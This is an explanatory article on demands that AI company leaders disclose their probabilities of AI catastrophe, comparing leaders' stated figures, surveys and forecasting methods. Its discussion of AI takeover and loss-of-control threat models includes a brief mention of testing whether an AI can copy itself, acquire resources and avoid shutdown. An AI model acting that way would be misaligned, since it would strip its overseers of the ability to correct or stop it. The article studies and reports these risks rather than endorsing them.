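# Public disclosure of AI leaders' views on catastrophic risk and humanity's future

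## Who is asking AI leaders to state their views, and what they ask for

A handful of companies, known as frontier AI developers, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose chief executive is Sam Altman; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021; and Google DeepMind, whose chief executive is Demis Hassabis. All three leaders have publicly endorsed the view that AI could cause human extinction, mostly in interviews, essays and open letters whose wording varies. Researchers, journalists, legislators and some of the companies' own employees want them to state more plainly, on the record, how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they want humanity to continue, and why they keep building AI.

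### The Coxon resignation

That request reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained the decision in seven posts on X. Coxon had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. "Self-improving" refers to AI systems that help build their own, more capable successors, a process known in the field as recursive self-improvement.

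Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...". In the lines that followed, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon accused many executives and senior researchers of choosing their words for the press "to sound sensible" and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately."

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), answered the same night. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest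 safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low. Hubinger was worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

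These replies are good evidence for the claim about belief, at least among researchers, but weaker evidence for the claim about concealment. Neither Hubinger nor Marks named an executive who says one thing to reporters and another at work, and Marks's remark about seniority was the closest either came. Coxon also had a limited view. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon reported having worked at Anthropic for four months and not having seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Coxon feared what pressure to race would do later.

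By September 13 the first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI over safety, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Paddo credits the difference to the current staff who confirmed the account. Fortune (2026) pointed instead to the political mood, and noted that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Nobody can tell from a view count which explanation is right. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the public learned that week that AI researchers routinely trade estimates of the chance of human extinction. Researchers had for years used the term p(doom) among themselves for a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

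Anthropic first responded through a spokesperson, who told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," had always been open about the risks, and favored a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. The spokesperson gave no company figure to compare with Hubinger's. Amodei went further a few days later, publishing an essay on September 12 that called on the industry to slow down. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by paddo). Altman endorsed the call for a slower pace, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*.

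The US government was less receptive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed the warning to a general fear of change and of data centers, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet", according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Michael was not a neutral judge, because the Pentagon was then in court with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models, and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal as a gift to China and, on September 14, called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*.

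Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) listed their ideas: a bill from Representative Ted Lieu to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, a planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and a proposal from Senator Ruben Gallego for a select committee. The Republican leadership, which controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. Almost all of this concerned the technology. Of the listed measures, only the select committee might have led to AI leaders answering questions about their beliefs, and only if its members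 chose to ask.

### One sentence from 2023

The leaders had already made one joint public statement. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. According to the statement, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, also signed.

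The statement was deliberately short because a longer text would have lost signatures, but its brevity also meant that it settled little. A signatory could think the chance of extinction was one in a thousand or one in two. The statement implies that extinction would be bad, but it does not define what the signatories would count as humanity surviving. The AI leaders who signed did not explain why they were building the technology they warned about, and they promised nothing. Most of what critics have asked for since then would fill one of these gaps.

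### Four things to disclose

People ask AI leaders for four things: their reason for building the technology despite the risk, a pledge to stop under certain conditions, a probability of catastrophe, and their stance on human survival. These requests are often treated as one, but a leader can answer one without answering the others.

Later in 2023, Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, asked why AI companies kept trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) despite the dangers they acknowledged. Three of the big developers accepted that misaligned AI might threaten humanity's existence. Their leaders admitted that they did not know how to make AGI safe, and hoped that some other AI would solve the problem for them. Barnett allowed that particular circumstances, such as competition from other countries, could make continuing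 more reasonable than it sounds, but argued that the companies should then tell the public and policymakers what those circumstances are. Barnett drafted a model statement in which a company would concede that its work could cause extinction, explain that its situation leaves it no better option, and add that it wishes things were otherwise.

One reader objected sharply to that last part, pointing out that OpenAI had already published its reasons. The company held that the benefits of AGI were so great that stopping forever would be neither possible nor desirable. The reader suggested that developers might not wish they could stop, in which case they could not honestly sign Barnett's text, and that this would be useful to know. Three years later, Coxon and Marks gave the race as the reason. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first"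 because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Marks cited both fear of less responsible competitors and commercial pressure; a company would be unlikely to volunteer the second reason.

A company that builds only because its rivals do should be willing to say what it would do if they stopped. It could make a conditional pledge, a promise to slow or stop if a stated condition is met. Barnett, a critic, included such a pledge in his model statement, but even it committed the company only to "strongly consider" stopping if it saw certain specific, checkable facts about the world. Bagiński and Buteau later suggested a firmer stance for people inside the companies, who could say openly that they will cooperate if enough others do and will otherwise compete to win. Amodei's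 essay of September 2026 is a partial answer, setting out a path from steps by a single company, through coordination among companies in democratic countries, to a global agreement that includes China. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

The most careful request for a probability came in another reply to Barnett. Its writer wanted each company to keep an official page on its website with its leadership's view of the risk, and sketched one with invented numbers. Leaders might put the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at around 10%, and the chance of the company's own AI doing so within five years at around 3%. They would give separate figures for an AI system taking over a large part of the world mostly by itself and for AI helping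 terrorists to kill on the same scale. The sketch specifies how many deaths count, whose system is responsible and, for one of the figures, by when. It would also make the companies define "catastrophe" and "AI safety", which they use constantly and loosely. An optimistic page would be just as useful, since outsiders could see exactly where they disagree with the company. Hubinger's reply meets this standard fairly well because it specifies an outcome and a period, but it is one employee's opinion and doesn't specify whose AI does the killing.

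A listener can't learn from any of these what a leader wants. Someone could think extinction is unlikely but not mind it much, or think it likely and be horrified. Some people in technology hold that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity, a view called successionism, and a p(doom) doesn't show whether the speaker holds it. In 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat directly asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated at some length before saying yes. The exchange became notorious because most people assume the answer needs no thought.

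### The charge of saying one thing in private

Coxon's claim that leaders hide their fear was not new. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who headed the AI start-up Conjecture, and Gabriel "Gabe" Alfour, a co-founder, made it against AI leaders and also against the researchers and funders who worry about AI safety. They reported that the same reasoning kept coming up in their conversations: it would be best to stop progress toward AGI, but that isn't feasible, and anyone who calls for it will lose influence over what is feasible, so it is wiser to be tactical and avoid outright falsehoods. Leahy and Alfour called this lying. They wrote that many heads of AI companies will say privately that the work would stop in a saner world, but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race.

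Leahy and Gabe also said that when they argued for a stop, politicians and others told them they were in the minority, since most experts seemed content with plans to continue under safeguards. If many of those experts privately agreed with Leahy and Gabe, the people they spoke to were making decisions based on a false picture of expert opinion.

Readers raised two fair objections. The first was to the word "lying". Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and nobody would call that person a liar. The second, more fundamental objection was that the people who stay silent may simply not believe the work should stop. A norm that treats silence as concealment makes their honest disagreement look like dishonesty, and they have no way to rebut the charge. Leahy and Gabe named no leader and produced no record of a private remark, so outsiders had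 only their word.

There was some public evidence that AI leaders toned down their views. One reader pointed to a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs. Altman talked about jobs, and mentioned causing "significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, complained that Altman had not named his worst fear. He did not mention extinction in that answer. The charge fits Amodei less well, because he had given interviewers a p(doom) of up to 25% by 2023 and repeated that number to Axios in 2025.

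Some requests are addressed to AI companies' staff rather than their leaders. Bagiński and Buteau argue that people who join these companies to make them safer, and who think the race is unacceptably dangerous, should say so publicly and call for a ban on AGI. Those with influence should also press their employer to promise not to retaliate, and should make any refusal public. In their view, staff who stay silent are exposed to the corrupting influence of the workplace without a public statement to hold themselves to. Their silence also gives cover to colleagues who joined for the money and can claim the same hidden motives. It also prevents common knowledge, where everyone knows a thing and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who suspects that half their colleagues are frightened will act differently from one who has seen them say so. Some of this has happened. In July 2026,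 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and Coxon's posts ended with an appeal to former colleagues not to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

### The case for disclosure, and the first doubts

The moral argument for disclosure starts from consent. People who impose a risk on others normally owe them an account of it, and in this case the others are everyone alive. Axios compared Hubinger's reply to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison only partly holds, because passengers could leave the plane but nobody can opt out of the risk from AI. Disclosure therefore cannot deliver consent in the ordinary sense, but it can give people grounds to object through politics. This was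 also Coxon's position. As Stanciuc (2026) put it in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, private companies should not be making this decision alone.

The practical argument for disclosure is that it would improve policy. Lawmakers decide how strictly to regulate an industry partly on how dangerous they think it is, and the people who run AI companies have seen systems that nobody outside has. The reader who recalled Altman's testimony thought that an executive with a p(doom) of even 10% was obliged to report it fully to an elected government that asks. Disclosure also makes leaders accountable, which may be its most lasting benefit. If a leader says "we build because our rivals would otherwise get there first", others can test that claim as the rivals change course, which they can't do if the leader has only ever said that AI brings benefits and risks.

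But companies may have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Another of Barnett's readers worried that a developer that admitted to a 10% chance of killing a billion people would lose customers to a rival that called such talk fearmongering, and that regulators might target the developer but not the rival. Companies could try to avoid this by publishing simultaneously, although antitrust law might make that difficult. But someone in the same discussion pointed out that Amodei's public numbers had done Anthropic no visible harm. That still looked true in September 2026, when the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

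That valuation adds to the suspicion of insincerity. Critics have long said that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful and to invite regulation that only the largest firms could afford. Coxon anticipated the charge ("This is not a marketing stunt") and had given up equity in Anthropic two months before it would have vested, though Coxon still held equity in OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks gave up nothing comparable, and their employer was weeks from an expected share offering. But it is hard to see what a company gains from telling investors that it has no plan for its central problem.

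Other critics doubt that honest answers would change anything. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that each new warning leaves the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Paddo wrote that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", since he agreed about the danger and carried on building. This is too harsh, because in the essay where he agreed with Coxon, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Altman promised to match it, and neither had offered as much a week earlier. It is unclear whether Coxon's posts caused those promises, because Altman and other OpenAI leaders had been voicing similar alarm in the days before Coxon resigned.

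Vagueness may be the hardest of these problems to fix. The editors at Axios thought members of Congress needed to hear the insiders' warnings, but in the same paragraph called those warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Inside an AI company, Axios observed, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, but people outside heard it as they would a failure rate for an airliner or a drug. The computer scientist and writer Newport interpreted it as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

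## What a stated probability of catastrophe does and does not tell a listener

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something will happen, much as a bettor's odds do. It differs from an engineer's failure rate, which comes from counting failures, because there are no human extinctions to count. A listener can learn from the number only if they know which outcome it refers to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people who give a p(doom) mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

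The definition of doom can greatly change one person's stated probability. A small online poll asked people who follow AI risk to pick the mildest outcome they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count AI taking control of the world without mass deaths as doom. The poll's organizer put 15% on AGI causing mass loss of life and 60% on AGI taking control without it. The organizer's p(doom) is therefore 15% if only mass death counts and 75% if losing control counts as well.

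### One set of beliefs, three numbers

Conditions cause as much confusion as definitions. Suppose a person believes three things:

- There is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years.
- If someone builds it, there is a 25% chance that humans lose control of it.
- If humans lose control, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies.

Multiplying all three probabilities gives a 10% chance of extinction (0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50). Multiplying only the first two gives a 20% chance of losing control (0.80 × 0.25). If an interviewer asks how dangerous superintelligence would be, the answer is 25%, because the question assumes that someone builds it. The same person could give all three answers without changing their mind.

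Two people can also agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and still report very different numbers. If a second person accepts the 25% but sees only an 8% chance of superintelligence within ten years, that person's figure for loss of control is 2% instead of 20%. They disagree only about timing, but in a headline they would appear as an alarmist and a skeptic. The ten-year limit applies only to building superintelligence, so its consequences could come later. The 10% excludes deaths that occur without a loss of control, such as those from a virus that a terrorist designed with AI.

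### What the leaders have said

Amodei has given a number more often than most, but he has described the event differently each time. In October 2023, on the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. The campaign group ControlAI includes the remark in its collection of dated quotations. At a summit in September 2025, he was asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, and gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In June 2026 he told Bloomberg much the same. The summary that accompanies the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), puts his estimate of the chance of civilizational collapse at 10% to 25%, and adds that he thinks Anthropic's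 actions lower the risk more than they raise it. None of these descriptions mentions extinction or a deadline. Civilization could collapse and leave billions of people alive, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship would surely count as things going really badly.

Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, has been more specific. In February 2025 he gave an 80% chance of a good outcome and "only 20% chance of annihilation", which leaves no room for anything in between. The next month Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", and when Cruz asked for a time frame, he said five to ten years. He had given an event, a number and a period, which is more than the other chief executives have offered. But in January 2026 he was confident that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by 2030, and in February,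 also according to ControlAI, he called it foolish to assume that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Together, these views imply a p(doom) far above 20% if the definition includes loss of control.

Altman gives no number. In July 2026 a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He answered "very low" and refused to give even a range, saying that anyone who could name an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Nine months earlier he had said "Yes" when asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence. These answers are compatible, since the greatest threat can still be a small one, but a listener who heard only one of them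 would get the wrong idea of his views. His remark in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world" is harder to reconcile with "very low", unless he was joking. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he told Fortune's editor in September 2026 that no gamble with humanity is OK, but without a number a listener can't tell how large a risk he would call a gamble.

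Hassabis declines on principle to give a number. In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for the probability that human civilization destroys itself, a question that, as worded, also covers nuclear war. Hassabis said he had no figure because one would imply precision that does not exist, but he called the risk "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He did not know how capable AI would become, how quickly, or how controllable it would be. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, a listener's summary, records that in an earlier interview he called it nonsense to put a probability on the risk and pointed to the disagreement between Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, as a sign that nobody knows. But disagreement among experts is a reason to give a wide range, and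 "non-negligible" is already a claim about probability, though it doesn't specify a threshold. A colleague, Lila Ibrahim, said only that the risk was "not zero" in Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

Remarks by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, show why it helps to check a quotation against the original. Axios quoted him in 2025 as optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios, "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and ControlAI made a similar cut. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, the words are "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Taken literally, this comes close to denying that the risk is high. He probably misspoke, because he went on to express faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment", which makes more sense if the risk is high. Either way,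 the shortened quotation turns an unclear remark into a plain admission. He gave no number in the interview.

The newest figures come from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In a November lecture, he said that developing AI "along the most rapid trajectory" would mean "something like a coin flip" of an AI takeover. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that AI misalignment would end normal life for his listeners within a year, "because you are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage". In the quoted remarks, the one-year period applies only to the 20% figure, and the coin flip depends on everyone building as fast as possible. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) nevertheless presented the coin flip as odds for the next year or so.

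| Person | Probability given | Event | Time span or condition | Later remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% (October 2023, June 2026); 25% (September 2025) | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization; things going "really, really badly"; civilizational collapse | None | "We need to slow down" (September 2026) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Declines; "very low" (July 2026) | AI wiping out humanity | None | No gamble with humanity is OK (September 2026) |
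| Elon Musk, xAI | 20% (February 2025); 10–20% (March 2025) | Annihilation | None in February; 5 to 10 years in March | Humans will not control far more intelligent AI (February 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Declines; "non-zero", "probably non-negligible" (July 2025) | Civilization destroying itself | None | His colleague Lila Ibrahim: "not zero" (August 2026) |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | None (June 2025) | "p(doom) scenarios" | None | – |
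| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | About 50% (November 2026) | AI takeover | If developers build as fast as possible | – |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | About 20% (November 2026) | Listeners dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage | Within a year | – |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Dismisses the question | Doom, undefined | None | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted in September 2026) |

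Amodei's latest remark in the table comes from CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and LeCun's from Axios.

Ranking these people by their numbers makes little sense, though journalists often do it. Shontell described Amodei's p(doom) as slightly higher than Musk's, but Musk meant everyone dying and Amodei meant something that most people might survive, so Amodei could easily think extinction less likely than Musk does. Time spans get lost too. Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an article criticizing the industry for false precision, restated it as a chance that AI destroys us by 2030, which cuts ten years to about four.

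### What a usable statement must fix

A listener can use a probability if the speaker names the event, gives a deadline, states any condition, and says whether doom includes people surviving but losing control. With invented numbers, a speaker might say, "If someone builds AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, I see a 12% chance that humanity is extinct ten years later, and a further 15% chance that people are alive but permanently unable to correct or stop AI systems." The two outcomes don't overlap, so a listener who counts both as doom can add them to get 27%. A listener who wants the overall risk by some date also needs the speaker's probability that someone will build such AI early enough.

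A leader who states a probability should also say what they assume other people will do. Christiano's estimate of even odds assumes the fastest possible development. He said that the risk stays exceptionally high "even with realistic policy responses", but he gave no separate number for that case. A leader who expects governments to step in may give a low figure that depends entirely on their doing so. Pichai came close to saying this when he argued that if p(doom) were really high, all of humanity would unite to bring it down. An estimate that already assumes such a response could mislead a legislator who reads it as a reason not to act.

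It also helps to know whether the speaker is giving a personal judgment or averaging it with other people's. Hinton said in June 2024 that he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because others thought it was lower. His usual public figure is 10% to 20%. He can be sincere in giving both figures, since a sensible person often moves toward the views of informed colleagues. But if everyone does that before speaking, the public hears one shared opinion many times and may mistake it for independent confirmation.

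A speaker can clearly define a catastrophe and the conditions for it and still not know how likely it is. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked for the probability of human extinction from AI. He specified extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, then answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

### Why nobody can keep score

People learn whether to trust a weather forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the weather. A common method is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is p but reports r. Counting extinction as 1 and survival as 0, the penalty is (1 − r)² if extinction happens and r² if it does not. The forecaster therefore expects a penalty of

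p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which can be rearranged as (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only r, so the best policy is to set r equal to p and report the truth. That is why forecasters use this kind of score.

Extinction breaks it, because nobody would be left to collect the penalty. The first term disappears and the expected penalty becomes

(1 − p)r².

The expected penalty is smallest when the stated probability, r, is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for saying so, and someone who thinks it is 90% expects a penalty of 0.081. Either would expect no penalty for reporting zero. Reporting zero also minimizes the expected penalty under any other formula in which the penalty rises with r and only survivors can impose it.

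Even if forecasters ignored the incentive and answered honestly, we would learn little from humanity's survival about who had been right. If one person gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 1%, they give survival 90% and 99%. Surviving the decade would therefore raise the odds favoring the second view over the first by a factor of only 1.1. Weather forecasters can be judged by their errors over hundreds of forecasts, but there is only one humanity on which to test forecasts of extinction.

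A forecast that humanity will lose control of AI but survive is somewhat easier to score than a forecast of extinction, because people would be alive to score it. But they might argue for years about whether control was really gone, and no one could confirm at any given date that the loss was permanent.

### Substitutes for a score

A bet on human extinction can work if the person who doubts it pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about extinction from AI. Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Paying first lets Yudkowsky use the money before any catastrophe. But the bet is also a loan. Doubling the money over 13 years amounts to about 5.5% interest a year above inflation, and someone who saw no danger at all might borrow on those terms.

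Another method is to score forecasters against each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed having two skilled groups predict each other's estimates and rewarding them for accuracy. If the groups cannot communicate, the obvious strategy for each is to give its best estimate of the truth. In a test on ordinary questions with checkable answers, this produced forecasts about as accurate as conventional scoring did. In a second test, separate teams estimated how many lives various Covid policies would save, which nobody could observe directly, and reached similar answers. But the method rewards agreement, so it does not penalize a mistake that everyone shares. Its results also depend on who the other forecasters are. This matters in a field where the typical estimates of two capable groups can differ by a factor of nearly eight, as the tournament results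 below show.

A third approach is to forecast earlier events that would show whether catastrophe is becoming more or less likely. Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by asking 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical, to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

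Some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and later reviewed the questions that had come due. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, had given it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress. Yet the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was. A leader who forecasts AI capabilities well has earned some trust on timing, one input to p(doom), but not yet on what happens if control fails.

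### Researchers and professional forecasters

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to the latest survey of AI researchers favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This policy preference cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because a researcher who puts the risk at 2% might want to slow down, while one who puts it at 20% might want to continue for the medical benefits.

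*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of probability estimates, covering 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, describes the 2022 tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone and then argued in teams.

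| Study | Who answered | Event and deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 11 people concerned about AI | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 11 skeptics | The same | 0.12% |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment; no deadline | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers | The same outcome, because humans cannot control AI; no deadline | 10% |
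| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers | AI causes that outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| Karger and colleagues | AI experts | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
| Karger and colleagues | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Karger and colleagues | Superforecasters | The same | 2.13% |

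Amodei's 10% to 25% for a civilization-scale catastrophe is above the typical researcher's estimate but not unusual. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The closest match to Amodei's estimate is probably the tournament question about a tenth of humanity dying, where the experts' median of 12% falls inside his range. Musk's 10% to 20% for annihilation within a decade is far above the 3% that the tournament's experts gave for extinction, even though their estimate covered the rest of the century.

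These medians are not a neutral standard, though. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people who find the subject important may have been more willing to answer. Publishing machine learning papers also does not make someone good at forecasting extinction. The superforecasters are good at forecasting, but mostly over months or a few years, and they underestimated how fast AI would progress. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the two groups' views hardly converged after months of argument.

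A stated probability can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 5% for AI causing extinction or disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two versions, and naming a mechanism seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. Asking only about the next 100 years left the median at 5%.

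Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect among members of the public. College graduates who were asked for a percentage gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. Others, who saw examples of very rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 30 million. Most people have no settled opinion about this probability for a survey to discover, and some AI leaders may not either.

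Changing a question's wording can also reveal agreement. The two sides in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues gave probabilities of catastrophe by 2100 that differed more than a hundredfold. But when the question covered the next thousand years, and included major population decline and very low well-being as well as extinction, the skeptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was about timing and severity, which listeners can't learn from a p(doom) given without a time frame or a definition of doom.

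### Whether a rough number is worth having

Some critics conclude that the numbers are worthless. Shendruk objects that a figure like 10% isn't based on data and makes a wild claim sound scientific. Hinton largely agrees, though he gives such figures himself. Axios reported that he told CNN, about people who estimate these probabilities, "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

The usual reply is that even a rough estimate is enough to show that the risk isn't negligible. Suppose a leader says 10% and could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The risk would still be between 2% and 50%. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, the lowest tournament figure, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A government can decide that the problem deserves serious attention without knowing whether the true figure is 5% or 20%.

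A stated probability of catastrophe is better evidence of what a leader believes than of what is true. If Amodei says 10% to 25%, he can't later claim to have thought the danger trivial, and the public can ask why he accepts it. But a gut feeling doesn't show that the real risk exceeds 2%, because it might be off by a factor of a thousand. To determine whether the risk is that high, listeners need to know the reasons behind the number and judge them for themselves.

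Words tell a listener less than numbers do about how large a speaker thinks the risk is. "Not zero" rules out almost nothing, since the chance that an asteroid ends humanity this century is also not zero. Hassabis, who calls the risk "non-negligible", is at least saying that it is large enough to matter. Altman's "very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the first would mean 80 million expected deaths and the second 8,000.

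## What leaders say about whether humans should remain, and how to ask

Even a carefully defined probability of human extinction doesn't show whether the speaker thinks extinction would be bad. Suppose two executives both put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 at 20%. The first dreads it, while the second thinks AI systems would be worthy heirs and that a universe full of them would be no worse than one with people in it. Only the first has much reason to spend money on reducing the risk.

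A speaker's preferences can also distort their stated p(doom). A successionist who expects AI to displace people slowly and peacefully may not call that doom, and so could honestly report a p(doom) of 5% while thinking it more likely than not that humans will be gone in two centuries.

### Firsthand and secondhand evidence

The best-known successionist remark is attributed to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, but the account comes from Musk. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he told the court that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Fortune (2026) reported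 that Musk traced the whole story of OpenAI to that insult.

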